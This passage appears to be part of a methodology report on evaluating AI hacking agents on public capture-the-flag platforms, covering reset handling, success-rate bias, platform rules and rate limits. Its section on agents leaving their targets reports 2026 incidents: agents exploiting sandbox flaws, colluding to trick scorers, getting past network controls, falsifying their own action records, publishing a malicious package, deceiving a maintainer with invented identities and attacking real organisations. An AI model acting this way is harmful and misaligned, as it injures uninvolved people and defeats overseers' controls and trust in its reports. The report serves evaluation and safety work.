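The average of one reset every eight hours is an assumption, and real resets probably cluster, for instance when one player resets machine after machine. At the same average rate, clustering makes a solve more likely to finish without a reset. If half of all days had no resets and the other half averaged one every four hours, a four-hour solve would finish without a reset 68% of the time instead of 61%.

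An evaluator who knows when the daily wipe happens can avoid much of the problem. A 15.4-hour run will fit between wipes if it starts within 8.6 hours after one, but a 42.6-hour run is too long to fit. A dedicated instance also has a limited lifetime, but it begins when the evaluator starts the machine. With a 24-hour maximum, the 15.4-hour run would fit as long as somebody extended the instance in time.

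### Detecting a reset and recovering from it

The evaluator's software can watch for interruptions while the agent works. It can check the machine's address and remaining time on the platform and test whether the target still answers. Once the agent has a foothold, the software can also place a small marker file on the target and check that it is still there.

| What the software finds | Likely cause |
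|---|---|
| The VPN gateway doesn't answer | The VPN connection has dropped |
| The gateway answers but the target doesn't | The machine is restarting, has expired or has a new address |
| The target answers but one service doesn't | The service has crashed |
| Everything answers but the marker file is gone | Somebody has reset the machine |

These checks are easy to run, but they aren't perfect. In a shared lab, another player may delete the marker file, and the file is one more leftover for others to find. The evaluator also has to decide whether to tell the agent about a reset. It seems fair to tell the agent, since a human player would normally find out.

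After a reset, the agent can repeat the steps that worked. This is usually much faster than finding them, if the agent or the evaluator's software has kept the exact commands. Repeating them still takes time and model calls, and some exploits don't work every time.

The cost is far higher if the agent has to start from nothing after every reset. With random resets, the average total time until it gets T uninterrupted hours is:

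(e^(λT) − 1) / λ

If a shared lab resets every eight hours on average, a four-hour solve would take 5.2 hours including failed starts. A 15.4-hour solve would take about 47 hours, and a 42.6-hour solve about 68 days. Long runs on a shared lab are therefore hardly practical unless the agent can recover its progress quickly.

Gordon's *Professional Lab Users Guide* describes a "Restore Point" feature that Hack The Box offers its corporate customers. When a player submits the root flag of a supported machine in a Professional Lab, the platform records a Restore Point. After the lab resets, the player can click a button to get a root shell on that machine again. The feature doesn't restore progress on partly solved machines.

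Restore Points could also distort a later run. The platform records which flags a player has submitted, so an agent on a second run from the same account might be able to get root access using flags submitted only in the first. The evaluator should use a new account or block the agent from using Restore Points.

The evaluator can also pause the clock while the target is unavailable. This matters most when the time limit is short. Meta gave its agents 15 minutes per attempt, so a one-minute restart would use up about 7% of the time. The evaluator has to pause the agent as well, or the agent can use the extra time to plan or crack passwords.

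Some evaluators limit the number of decisions instead of the time. Lovelace and colleagues allowed their autonomous agent 30 decisions on two of its main targets and 40 on the third. An outage uses up these decisions only if the agent keeps trying to reach the dead machine.

### Discarding interrupted runs

The evaluator can also discard the run and repeat it on a clean target, which is the simplest remedy but expensive for long runs. Help Net Security reports a median cost of $429 per solve for GPT-6 Astra on AISI's network. Discarding runs can distort the success rate if the evaluator chooses badly which ones to discard.

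Under their written rules, Lovelace and colleagues count a run only if the target works as intended and the run ends because of the agent's own behaviour. They exclude runs ended by a failed service, a lost network connection, a software crash or the model provider's refusal to help with an attack.

AISI also left an interrupted run out of its success rate, though it disclosed the interruption. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs and that the model succeeded in the other 11. Counting the interrupted run as a failure would lower the success rate from 100% to 92%.

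Discarding interrupted runs that failed but keeping those that succeeded biases the score upward. An evaluator may be tempted to do this because a success seems to prove that the interruption did no harm. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs. Sixty are undisturbed, and 30 of them succeed. The other 40 suffer a reset, after which the agent recovers and succeeds in 10 and fails in 30. Discarding those 30 failures leaves 40 successes in 70 runs, a success rate of 57%, compared with 50% for the undisturbed runs alone.

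| Which runs the evaluator counts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 runs | 40 | 40% |
| Only the 60 undisturbed runs | 30 | 50% |
| All runs except the 30 interrupted failures | 40 of 70 | 57% |

The agent succeeds half the time on undisturbed machines. The 57% score is too high because interrupted runs count only when they succeed. To avoid this, the evaluator should decide before testing which events disqualify a run, and apply that rule without looking at the result.

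Discarding every interrupted run can inflate the success rate, because failed runs often last longer than successful ones and are therefore more likely to be interrupted. An agent normally stops when it finds the flag, but may continue until its time runs out if it is stuck. Suppose an agent attacks 100 targets, solving 50 in one hour each and working on each of the other 50 until a four-hour limit. If resets occur at random, once every eight hours on average, about 44 of the 50 successful runs would escape a reset, but only about 30 of the 50 failed runs would. The success rate among the uninterrupted runs would be 59%, although the agent can solve only half of the targets. Repeating each discarded run on the same target until one finishes uninterrupted would remove this bias, because every target would then give a result. Some bias would remain if the agent sometimes solves a target quickly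 and sometimes gets stuck on it, because resets would still remove more of the long failures than of the short successes.

A better method is to count each run until it is interrupted. In this example, about 88 of the 100 runs reach the one-hour mark without interruption, and 44 of those succeed at that point, which gives the correct 50%. Statisticians use the same method in medical trials when patients drop out early.

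The evaluator also has to decide what counts as an outside interruption. If an agent's own exploit crashes the service it needs, the failure should probably count against the agent, because a real attacker would have lost access too. Lovelace and colleagues also exclude runs that reached the turn or decision limit while the agent was still making progress. This makes sense for studying how agents reason, but it overstates how often they succeed within a fixed budget, since running out of budget is a failure by that measure.

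## Agents that leave their assigned targets

When its target goes down, an agent may look for something else to attack instead of waiting for the target to come back. On a public hacking platform, many other systems are within reach. An agent can also leave a working target, for instance because it is stuck or misjudges which systems belong to the exercise.

An agent that leaves its assigned target can end up on another player's machine, in the platform's infrastructure, at an outside service such as a code-sharing website, or inside a real organisation that it has mistaken for its target. The cases described below, nearly all from 2026, happened in private evaluations, not on public hacking platforms. They show what capable agents can do when they have a way out of the test environment, but are only indirect evidence about Hack The Box or TryHackMe.

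### Other players on the network

An agent can most easily reach another player by scanning too many addresses. If the target's address is 10.10.11.82, scanning every address that starts with 10.10.11 covers 256 addresses, and scanning every address that starts with 10.10 covers 65,536. The wider scan takes longer but is just as easy to start, and an agent whose target has stopped responding has a reason to try it. In a multi-machine lab, the agent often has to scan widely, so it needs the lab's exact address range.

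An outdated address could also lead an agent to the wrong machine. After a dedicated instance expires, the platform may give its address to another player's machine. An agent that still uses the address from its original instructions would then attack that player's machine, which could look just like the agent's own after a reset. This can only happen if the platform reuses addresses and lets one player reach another's machine.

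If the agent attacks a practice machine that a player is using, the player may lose some progress, since a failed exploit can crash a service. The harm is more serious if the agent gets into the player's own computer, which may hold private files and passwords. The player has not agreed to let anyone attack that computer. Players often run a small web server on it to deliver tools to their target, and a scan would find that server.

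### Platform infrastructure

An agent that has run out of approaches to its target may start to explore the system around it. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* describes a small case. The two companies tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on ten web challenges in the second half of 2025. After all of one agent's attempts on its assigned website had failed, it turned to its sandbox, the closed environment in which it was running. A configuration error gave it access to a database about the running agents, where it found the flag and submitted it.

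Wiz Research and Irregular mention a similar example from OpenAI's 2024 documentation for its o1-preview model. In that example, the challenge's target was broken, and the model got the flag through the evaluation's own infrastructure.

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI did this on a much larger scale. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a benchmark where agents must exploit a given software vulnerability to obtain a flag. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, analysed about 1,300 transcripts, largely with the help of AI agents (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

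OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but all of them installed software from the same internal repository, which does not keep its users' activity separate. Some agents noticed traces of others there. About 1,200 eventually used the repository as a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of these agents had impossible tasks because the vulnerability they were supposed to exploit was not exploitable. They worked together on ways to trick the program that scored them.

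About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One agent had found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. The agents sought records of other ExploitGym runs to learn how the scoring worked. According to DT Next's *How OpenAI’s Rogue AI Agents Tried to Trick a Robot Detector*, OpenAI's agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they got past that control.

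Any evaluator who runs many agents at once could have the same problem, because giving each agent its own target doesn't separate agents that use the same software repository. On a public platform, an attack on the VPN gateway or the scoring system could interrupt service for every player, and an attack on player accounts could expose personal data.

### Outside services

An agent may try a credential it finds on its target at an outside service. Suppose a file on a practice machine contains an email address and a password. A human player would try them on the machine's own login page. An agent might also try them at the real email provider named in the address. The machine's author probably invented the password, but the address may belong to a real person, and the provider could lock that person's account after several failed logins.

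An agent may also use an outside service as a step in its attack. Anthropic found such a case when it reviewed its own evaluations after OpenAI's disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Anthropic's Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model broke into a real organisation's systems. All six were capture-the-flag challenges that involved Irregular, which builds and runs such tests for AI companies. Anthropic's prompt told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

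In one of the six runs, Mythos 5 found a fictional company's instructions for new programmers, which included installing a software package that did not exist. The model created a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that automatically checks new packages. The model obtained this company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems, although it had not known that the company existed.

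The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour two days before Anthropic published its review. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise with seven models on two simulated company networks. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

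In the most serious incident, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public project on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being vigilant.

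Agents can also attack a site they only have permission to read. In October 2026 the research company Trajectory Labs tested how agents respond to an impossible task. It asked them for the official answers to ten nonexistent problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?*, the agents' instructions included repeated orders never to give up or stop.

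TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that on 20 October about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's live website for administrator passwords and private records. (Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* gives the number of agents as 80, perhaps counting later tests too.) Nobody had told the agents to break in. Epoch AI noticed and set up a channel through which they could write to its staff. Within three hours it received 487 messages, some from agents posing as Epoch AI employees, and 36,411 requests to a decoy it had placed on the site. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that the agents obtained no private data.

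Trajectory Labs discovered what had happened when it read the transcripts, and it told Epoch AI the next morning. The two organisations moved the test to a local copy of the website. On 23 October some agents recognised the copy and found their way back to the real site, then did so again after Trajectory Labs blocked their first route. From 26 October Epoch AI agreed to further tests on its site. Trajectory Labs suspended all its tests on 2 November and acknowledged failings in its procedures, including running experiments without consent.

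Agents may try to hack websites even when nobody has asked them to. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, found traces of agents that seem to have been looking for public data. The agents probed the sites aggressively and made two crude hacking attempts, both of which failed. The records come from public web archives and scanning services, so it is hard to be sure who ran the agents.

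### Real organisations mistaken for targets

Evaluators often invent a company for the agent to attack, and a real company may have the same name. This happened in four of the six runs that Anthropic found. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target, found a real company with the same name on the internet, and attacked it instead. It obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.

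Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the company's engineers normally check that no real company or website uses a name they have made up, but they missed this website because it was little known. It adds that new websites appear all the time, so a name that is safe when the evaluator writes the challenge may not be safe a year later. The website was poorly protected, and Irregular thinks most leading models could have broken into it.

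Models from several of Irregular's customers, which Irregular doesn't name, attacked the same website. The software company Hexnode describes a similar-sounding OpenAI disclosure, in which a model exploited a real website that had the same name as a fictional target. Meta and Google have also acknowledged incidents, according to DT Next. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) adds Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. Some of these companies may be describing the same faulty challenge, so there were probably fewer separate failures than announcements.

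An agent can make this kind of mistake without a shared name. In Anthropic's remaining case, an unreleased research model could not reach its fictional target, so it looked for other targets online and scanned about 9,000. It broke into one company's web application using well-known techniques. It later noticed that the system had no connection to the challenge, concluded that the system was real, and stopped.

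The organisations in these cases had not agreed to any test and had no reason to expect one. Anthropic made contact with two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the break-in. Anthropic itself did not notice the earliest incident, in April, until its review in July.

### How often agents stray

| Evaluation | Size | Agents or runs that strayed | Internet access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's review | 141,006 runs | 6 runs broke into real systems | Open by mistake |
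| AISI's two simulated networks | 122 runs | 10 runs, with 19 unsanctioned actions | Open on purpose |
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | Tens of thousands of agents | About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face | Closed, but the agents got past the control |

Anthropic's figure is about one run in 23,500, while AISI's is one in 12. Irregular puts the frequency in its advanced simulations at below one in 10,000. At Anthropic's rate, 200 runs would have less than a 1% chance of producing even one break-in. At AISI's rate, about 16 of them would include an unsanctioned action.

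Much of this gap comes from what the two organisations counted. Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, while AISI also included failed attempts. Anthropic's total covers many kinds of runs, and in most of them the agent may have had no reason to look elsewhere. AISI's runs all came from one difficult exercise, and in some of them a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the permitted scope.

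AISI's runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub explaining how to reuse the accounts and files it had created there, and later agents found and used them. A single GPT-5.6 Sol run accounts for two of the 19 actions, so Mythos 5 must have left its assigned targets in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. That rate would poorly predict the results of a new test, because some of the nine agents were using what another agent had left behind.

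None of these rates applies directly to a public platform, but Anthropic's and AISI's figures suggest that an evaluator could watch hundreds of ordinary runs without seeing a problem, then see several on a hard or broken task.

### What carries over to public platforms

An evaluator who uses a public platform usually runs the agent on their own computer, which needs an internet connection to reach the platform's VPN and generally also the language model. A lab VPN typically carries only traffic meant for lab addresses. All other traffic leaves through the evaluator's ordinary connection, so the platform's firewall can't stop it. Unless the evaluator has blocked that traffic, the agent has the same open path to the internet as the agents in Anthropic's and AISI's tests.

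Targets can also become unreachable on public platforms, where machines expire and VPN connections drop. Two of Anthropic's three incidents began when the model could not reach its target. A properly tested machine has a solution, unlike the impossible tasks at OpenAI and Trajectory Labs, but an agent that can't find the solution may behave much as agents did on those tasks.

Agents are probably less likely to mistake a real company for their target on Hack The Box. Its machines generally use host names ending in ".htb", which don't resolve on the public internet, and evaluators tend to give the agent an IP address instead of a company name. But an agent that searches the web for the fictional company on a machine's home page could still find a real one. Irregular gave its models the target's internal addresses as well as its name, and a few still went to the real website.

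A private evaluation normally has no other players that an agent could reach with a careless scan. On a public platform, the firewall can partly protect other players, because traffic between players passes through the platform. The amount of protection varies by platform, so an evaluator should ask about it before connecting an agent.

The models in Anthropic's and AISI's cases also ran without some of their usual safeguards. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour it found. An evaluator with an ordinary commercial account would have those safeguards, though they might also block legitimate attacks on a practice machine. The Trajectory Labs tests are a reason to be cautious about relying on safeguards, because TecnoAndroid reports that the agents in those tests had the model's built-in protections switched on. Trajectory Labs identified the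 model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI has not verified that identification.

Agents in older evaluations on public platforms are less likely to have left their targets. Irregular's models usually strayed late, often after hundreds of steps, and a 15-minute attempt like Meta's may end before that. Earlier models also seem to have been less likely to look beyond the target. One of the ten challenges that Wiz Research and Irregular set in 2025 required the agent to search GitHub for leaked passwords. None of the three models solved it, because they kept attacking the website directly. In AISI's test less than a year later, an agent went to GitHub without being asked.

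### Written limits and enforced limits

An evaluator can tell the agent which systems it may attack, or can build a network that carries traffic only to those systems. Written limits are easier to set and probably prevent some mistakes about scope. Anthropic's prompt set no limits on where to look for the flag, and Anthropic thinks its models would probably not have used the internet if the prompt had clearly stated the scope.

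But written limits can leave gaps. According to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, AISI's prompt named the networks that were in and out of scope but did not explain how the agents could use the public internet, which they needed for downloading tools. AISI acknowledges that it gave no specific instructions against using the internet for other purposes or against deceiving people, because such instructions had not seemed necessary before.

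The agent also has to recognise that it has reached the limit, which is difficult when it believes everything around it is simulated. In Anthropic's test, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, and carried on. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that in AISI's test, an agent running the same model concluded that it probably was 2026 and that GitHub was "genuinely real". That agent still treated the developers there as part of the exercise and carried on.

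Anthropic may have made this worse by telling the model in its prompt that there was no internet access. If that had been true, any website the model found would have been part of the simulation. An evaluator on a public platform should therefore not tell an agent that everything it can reach is part of the exercise, since the VPN and the ordinary internet connection both lead to real people's computers.

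Even an agent that recognises that a target is off limits may attack it. All four Opus 4.7 runs eventually recognised that the company was real, but none stopped because of it. OpenAI's agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but joined in because they expected it to help the group. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that when Anthropic reviewed the AISI case, it found Mythos 5 "very difficult to shift" from its attack. Telling the model that it was dealing with real developers did not reliably stop it. The unreleased research model stopped by itself, which may be a sign that newer models are better at respecting such limits, but Anthropic warns against concluding much from one run.

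Other instructions can also encourage an agent to exceed the limit. Trajectory Labs told its agents never to give up, as a deliberate part of the test. Evaluators sometimes give similar instructions simply to keep an agent from stopping early. If a machine can't be solved, an agent can obey such an instruction only by repeating what it has already tried or by looking beyond that machine.

A network that enforces the scope blocks traffic to forbidden addresses regardless of the agent's assumptions or goals. This works only if the evaluator has set up the barrier correctly. OpenAI's agents got past their barrier, and Trajectory Labs kept blocking routes to Epoch AI's website while its agents found others. Allowing only a short list of addresses is safer than blocking known dangers one by one.

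However, some tasks need outside access. An agent may have to download a tool, and a realistic attack may involve searching public sources, as in the GitHub challenge. Irregular argues that tests without internet access can lose too much realism. This argument is weaker for most practice machines, because the evaluator can install the usual tools before the run.

### What straying does to the result

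An agent that leaves its assigned target can produce a false success. The agent in the Wiz Research and Irregular test submitted the correct flag without solving the web challenge, so an automatic scorer would have counted the challenge as solved.

OpenAI's agents could have done this on a large scale. Within hours of setting up their message board, they worked out how to produce the flag for any of their tasks. They believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, and much of their later activity, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to get around that check. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not implemented such a check. The agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, and succeeded in small ways in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated.

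Contact between agents can distort a comparison even when the flag is genuine. In one Trajectory Labs test, an agent shared a technique for breaking into a deliberately vulnerable copy of Epoch AI's website, and another agent used it to complete the task. The second agent's success depended on the first, as it would if a stranger had left an exploit on a shared machine. Resetting the target between runs wouldn't remove the shared technique, because it wasn't stored on the target.

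Straying can also make an agent look weaker than it is. An agent that scans thousands of unrelated systems has less time for its target, and if the target was unreachable, the failure is weak evidence of the agent's skill. A wide scope can hurt performance even when it is permitted. When Wiz Research and Irregular let their agents attack the whole domain that hosted the challenges, the agents solved fewer challenges and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much.

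The evaluator may also have to abandon the remaining runs. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, and AISI ended every run within an hour of its alert. On a public platform, the operator could close the evaluator's account, leaving the evaluator with only partial results.

A score based only on flags also hides differences that matter for safety. Anthropic's research model stopped attacking when it realised the company was real, so it finished without a flag. An agent that kept attacking the company and found no flag would also score zero.

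## Platform rules, account limits and rate limits

An agent can stay on its assigned machine and still break the platform's rules, because some platforms restrict who or what may use an account as well as what it may attack. Hack The Box's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in force since 1 April, bans AI agents unless a service agreement expressly authorises them. Hack The Box gave every player a private machine in January, but since April evaluators have needed this authorisation to run an agent on one. TryHackMe's policy of 28 August (2026) also bans AI agents, except through an interface that it provides for them.

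### Operating, training and evaluating

A platform may ban running agents on its service, training models on its content, or using that content to measure what a model can do. A study can break one of these rules without breaking the others.

A player who lets an agent earn points on their account is operating an agent, but may not be training or evaluating anything. A researcher can train a model on downloaded write-ups without connecting an agent to the platform. Copying a challenge to a private computer and scoring models on it is evaluation, even though no agent uses the platform. In an ordinary study, an agent attacks live machines and the researchers publish its success rate, so they need permission both to operate the agent and to evaluate it.

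### Hack The Box's rules since April 2026

Clause 6.1 bans operating bots, AI agents, language models and multi-agent systems that "directly access" any part of the service. The machines are part of the service, so the ban applies even if the agent runs on the evaluator's own computer and connects through the VPN. The clause may not cover the method of Nakano and colleagues, in which a person typed the commands the model proposed, since the model had no direct access.

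Clause 6.2 would cover that method, because it bans using the content to train, evaluate, test or benchmark an AI system. "Content" includes challenges, write-ups, hints, flags and methods. The ban applies to non-commercial research and to copies a researcher gets from someone else. Running a challenge on a private computer removes most of the technical hazards of a public platform, but the evaluator still needs permission.

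The ban also covers retired machines. Clause 8.3 lets players publish solutions to them for teaching and discussion, but it does not allow any use that Hack The Box prohibits elsewhere. Hack The Box's *User Agreement* (2026) repeats the ban and classes a breach as both a breach of contract and an infringement of the company's intellectual property. A court might not agree that every breach is an infringement.

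The rules on active machines also make it harder to publish evidence. Clause 8.2 forbids sharing solutions to active content, and the transcript of a successful run is a solution. With 20 active machines and one retired each week, a machine stays active for about 20 weeks, so an evaluator who picks the newest machines may have to wait that long before publishing the transcripts.

Users who have permission to run an agent must still follow the other rules. Clause 3.1 limits attacks to the machines and address ranges assigned to the user, and clause 3.2 forbids using the labs or the VPN to scan or attack anything outside the service. An agent that scans too widely could break clause 3.1 in seconds. Attempted violations count as actual ones, even if the agent doesn't get into anything.

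Clause 3.4 requires users who find something that doesn't belong in a training environment, such as personal data or working credentials for a real system, to stop immediately and report it. Agents have often judged badly whether something belongs there, and an agent left unattended overnight may neither stop nor report what it finds.

Clauses 4.1 to 4.4 forbid overloading the service, interfering with another user's progress, bypassing rate limits, and attacking the website, the scoring system or the programming interface (API). Clause 4.7 also bans falsifying source addresses. An agent could break this rule inadvertently, because Nmap has an option for sending scans that seem to come from other computers, and hacking guides often describe it.

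Hack The Box allows each person one account, which only they may use, and holds them responsible for everything that happens on it. The company looks for violations through automated monitoring and user reports, and staff review flagged activity before it acts. It can then issue a warning, remove points, suspend the account or ban the user permanently. It promises to make penalties proportionate and to consider intent, which should help an evaluator whose authorised agent makes a mistake, but a serious violation can still lead to a permanent ban without warning.

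### What an evaluator could have assumed before

The older rules probably applied to most of the Hack The Box evaluations published so far. Hack The Box's *User Agreement on Acceptable Use of the Services* (2022) does not mention AI agents. It bans automated tools that harvest data from the service, but an agent that attacks a machine is not obviously harvesting data. An evaluator could have regarded the agent as a hacking tool, like the scanners that players use.

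Hack The Box's terms already made it doubtful that researchers could run agents on the platform. Users could use the service only to train in cybersecurity, and an agent on their account isn't clearly doing that. They also needed written permission to use it for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". Because that phrase ends a clause about building rival products, a researcher might have read it as a rule for competitors, but Hack The Box could equally have read it as covering any benchmark.

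Hack The Box's publicity would have encouraged the more relaxed reading. In April 2025, the company and Palisade Research, which studies the risks of AI, held a contest between eight teams of AI agents and 403 human teams. Five of the AI teams solved 19 of the 20 challenges. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) then promoted the platform as "the ultimate testbench for cybersecurity AI agents". The contest was an authorised event, so the article did not give permission to run agents on ordinary accounts, but a reader could easily have concluded that agents were welcome.

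### TryHackMe, PentesterLab and other services

TryHackMe distinguishes more clearly between human and agent use. A learner may ask an AI assistant to explain a concept, but may not give an agent their credentials and let it work through the platform. A separate clause bans using the content to train, evaluate or benchmark AI. Unlike Hack The Box's clause, it has no exception for authorised use, although TryHackMe could still agree to waive it.

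TryHackMe also forbids attacking or scanning another user's machine or session. This rule matters on its VPN, where players can reach one another's addresses. TryHackMe records lab launches, flag entries and network activity inside the labs, and it can suspend an account without notice. It immediately and permanently terminates the account of anyone who attacks a third party from its infrastructure or escapes from a lab. If the breach is systemic, it may suspend everyone in the organisation, so an evaluator's colleagues could lose access too.

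PentesterLab, which teaches web hacking and code review, has the most detailed ban on evaluation. Its *Terms and Conditions* (2026) forbid using its exercises to test or demonstrate any AI system or security tool, even a tool that a person operates. The terms do not ban running an agent as such, but the restrictions apply to whatever an agent does under a user's account.

Some services have narrower rules. DFIR Labs lets users investigate the traces of intrusions, and The DFIR Report's *Terms and Conditions of Service* forbid using the material to train, develop, validate or refine AI. The terms do not mention agents or benchmarks, but they ban processing the material outside the lab. An agent whose model runs on another company's servers would probably break that ban, because it sends those servers much of what it reads.

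In August 2025, the *Terms of Service* of picoCTF, which Carnegie Mellon University runs for school students, had no rule on AI. picoCTF allows tools from the internet but requires users to "solve the problems themselves". It is debatable whether a student who starts an agent meets that requirement.

| Service | Operating an agent | Training AI on the content | Evaluating AI with the content |
|---|---|---|---|
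| Hack The Box | Only under a service agreement | Only under a service agreement | Only under a service agreement |
| TryHackMe | Only through an interface it provides | Banned | Banned |
| PentesterLab | Not banned as such | Banned | Banned, for security tools too |
| The DFIR Report | Not named, but outside processing is banned | Banned | Not named, but "validating" AI is banned |
| picoCTF (August 2025) | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule |

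iximiuz Labs, a training service for Linux and server software, takes the opposite approach. iximiuz Labs' *What is Labs MCP* invites users to connect AI tools and let them use its Linux machines. An example in iximiuz Labs' *Labs MCP · Model Context Protocol* shows an agent starting a machine and running commands on it, and users decide what the agent may do. But iximiuz Labs is not a hacking platform, so its invitation is no substitute for permission to attack a vulnerable target.

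### Why platforms restrict agents

Hack The Box wants its rankings to reflect people's own skill, and an agent could distort them quickly. The company bases a player's rank on the share of active content they have solved. Its introduction to its labs gives a formula that counts a root flag as one unit, a user flag as half a unit and a challenge as a tenth. If there were 100 active challenges alongside the 20 machines, an agent that solved every machine but no challenges would have 30 of the 40 available units, or 75%, enough for the rank of "Elite Hacker".

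The platforms also want to protect their content. PentesterLab says its restriction is meant to preserve the value of its exercises and their use in education. Exercises lose some of that value when their solutions circulate, and an agent produces a written solution every time it succeeds.

Stability is another concern, because an agent can send scans and password guesses for days without a break and an evaluator may run dozens of agents at once. Hack The Box also has a commercial interest that it does not list among its reasons, since it sells AI testing, including the AI Range, which it launched in December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Outside researchers who want to use Hack The Box machines to check the company's claims about AI agents must first ask it for access.

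### Limits that look like failed attacks

Rate limits can affect authorised agents as well as unauthorised ones. Hack The Box and TryHackMe both forbid users to get around them, but neither company's policy specifies a numerical limit. A limit may slow requests down, reject them with an error message or drop them silently. Silent drops distort measurements the most because the agent can't detect them.

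Rate limits can make a port scan miss open ports. A computer has 65,535 numbered ports for the most common type of connection, and each service listens on one or more of them. The scanner sends a probe to each port. An open port sends back an acceptance, a closed one normally sends a refusal, and no reply usually means that a firewall has blocked the probe. If the platform drops a probe to an open port because the agent is scanning too fast, the scanner also gets no reply and leaves that port off its list of open ports.

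Suppose the limit randomly drops 20% of probes and the machine has three open ports. A scanner that probes each port once has a 51% chance (0.8³) of finding all three. Retrying unanswered ports once raises the chance to 88%. Real limits tend to drop probes in bursts, so an immediate retry may help less. If the scanner misses the port of the only vulnerable service, the agent will spend its run attacking the wrong services.

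Scanning slowly enough to avoid the limit can take too long. A scan of every port takes about a minute at 1,000 probes per second but 22 minutes at 50 per second, which is longer than the 15 minutes Meta allowed for an entire attempt.

If the platform drops the request that contains the correct password during password guessing, the agent may rule that password out and never try it again. The same can happen if the target itself locks an account after several wrong guesses. But that lockout may be part of the exercise, and triggering it is the agent's own mistake.

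A limit can also make an evaluator record a success as a failure. This happens when an agent submits the correct flag while the platform is refusing requests from its account, and the evaluator's software treats the refusal as a wrong answer. The software should save the platform's exact response and submit the flag again after a pause.

Hack The Box can also restrict access to the whole account while it investigates a possible violation. From the agent's command line, this could look like an expired machine or a dropped VPN connection, so the evaluator should check the account before counting the run as a failure.

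Rules written for people can make a fast success look suspicious. In its *Rules of the Game* for the Proving Grounds practice machines, OffSec expects learners to need at least 15 minutes to get the flags. An agent that knows the weakness may need two minutes. If Meta's agents had fully compromised a machine there within their time limit, they would have finished sooner than OffSec expects of a person.

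### One machine at a time

Suppose an evaluator wants to test four models on ten machines, with ten attempts per model on each machine and two hours per attempt. That is 400 runs, or 800 hours. If only one machine can run at a time, the study will take 33 days without a break.

Before Hack The Box moved to dedicated instances, Gordon wrote that the platform did not let anyone have two active instances at once. The company mentioned no change to this limit when it announced the move, so the limit probably still applies, but an evaluator should ask Hack The Box.

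The table shows how much the limit matters. Its last column is based on 15.4 hours per run, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on the UK AI Security Institute's private network.

| Machines running at once | 400 runs of 2 hours | 400 runs of 15.4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 days | 257 days |
| 4 | 8 days | 64 days |
| 10 | 3.3 days | 26 days |
| 40 | 20 hours | 6.4 days |

Hack The Box allows one account per person, so opening more is not a solution. Four colleagues could each have an account and divide the runs among them. But each must be the only user of their account, so they would still need Hack The Box's permission to connect an agent.

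A study that lasts 33 days may also fail to give every model the same test. Four or five of Hack The Box's 20 active machines will retire in that time. If the evaluator chose ten at random, about two of them are likely to retire. An agent with web access could then find the official write-ups for those machines, so a model tested in the last week may have an advantage over one tested in the first that is unrelated to skill. The company that hosts a model may also update it during the study.

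A ban in the middle of the study is worse. If it comes after 200 of the 400 runs, an evaluator who has been testing the four models one after another will have complete results for two and none for the others. Giving every model one attempt at every machine before starting a second round would instead leave all four with five attempts per machine. This order also spreads the effect of retired machines more evenly across the models. It doesn't prevent a ban, though, and if the models share one account, the most aggressive one can get it banned and end testing for all four.

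Hack The Box promises to decide appeals within ten business days. After a permanent ban, the user can ask for a second review, which takes up to ten more business days. An evaluator who ran agents without authorisation would have few grounds for appeal.

### Access through the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets AI applications find and use the functions of other services. An agent connected to a hacking competition through MCP can start a target or submit a flag without using the website.

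Hack The Box announced MCP support for its competition platform in June 2025 (b3rt0ll0, pzyc0 and Gmar, 2025, *Introducing the MCP Server for CTF competitions at Hack The Box*). From 28 July, players could connect an AI tool by generating a personal access token (b3rt0ll0, 2025, *Integrating AI tools into cyber team assessments*). The company also opened a practice event for trying the connection (Hack The Box, *Experience MCP in action with a new CTF TryOut*).

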